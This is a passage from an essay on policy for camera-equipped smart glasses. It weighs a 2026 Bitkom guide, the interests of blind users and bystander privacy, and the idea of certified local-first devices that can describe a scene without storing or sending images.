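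On the other side, Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association, argues for making accessibility a binding test and for better product design instead of bans. Bitkom's members would benefit from that policy. Two organizations for blind people supported camera glasses in practice by giving them to veterans in Detroit. Blind people also have reasons to want limits, since Akter and colleagues' blind respondents worried more about bystanders' privacy than their own.

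Bitkom's guide also distinguishes a camera that records from one that only processes an image. A venue could use this distinction to forbid recordings but allow glasses that describe a scene and keep nothing. But staff can't tell by looking which kind a visitor is wearing, and a photo sent to the cloud may still leave a copy. A local-first device that can't store or send images would make such a rule easier to defend, if an independent body certified it and the wearer could show the certificate at the door.
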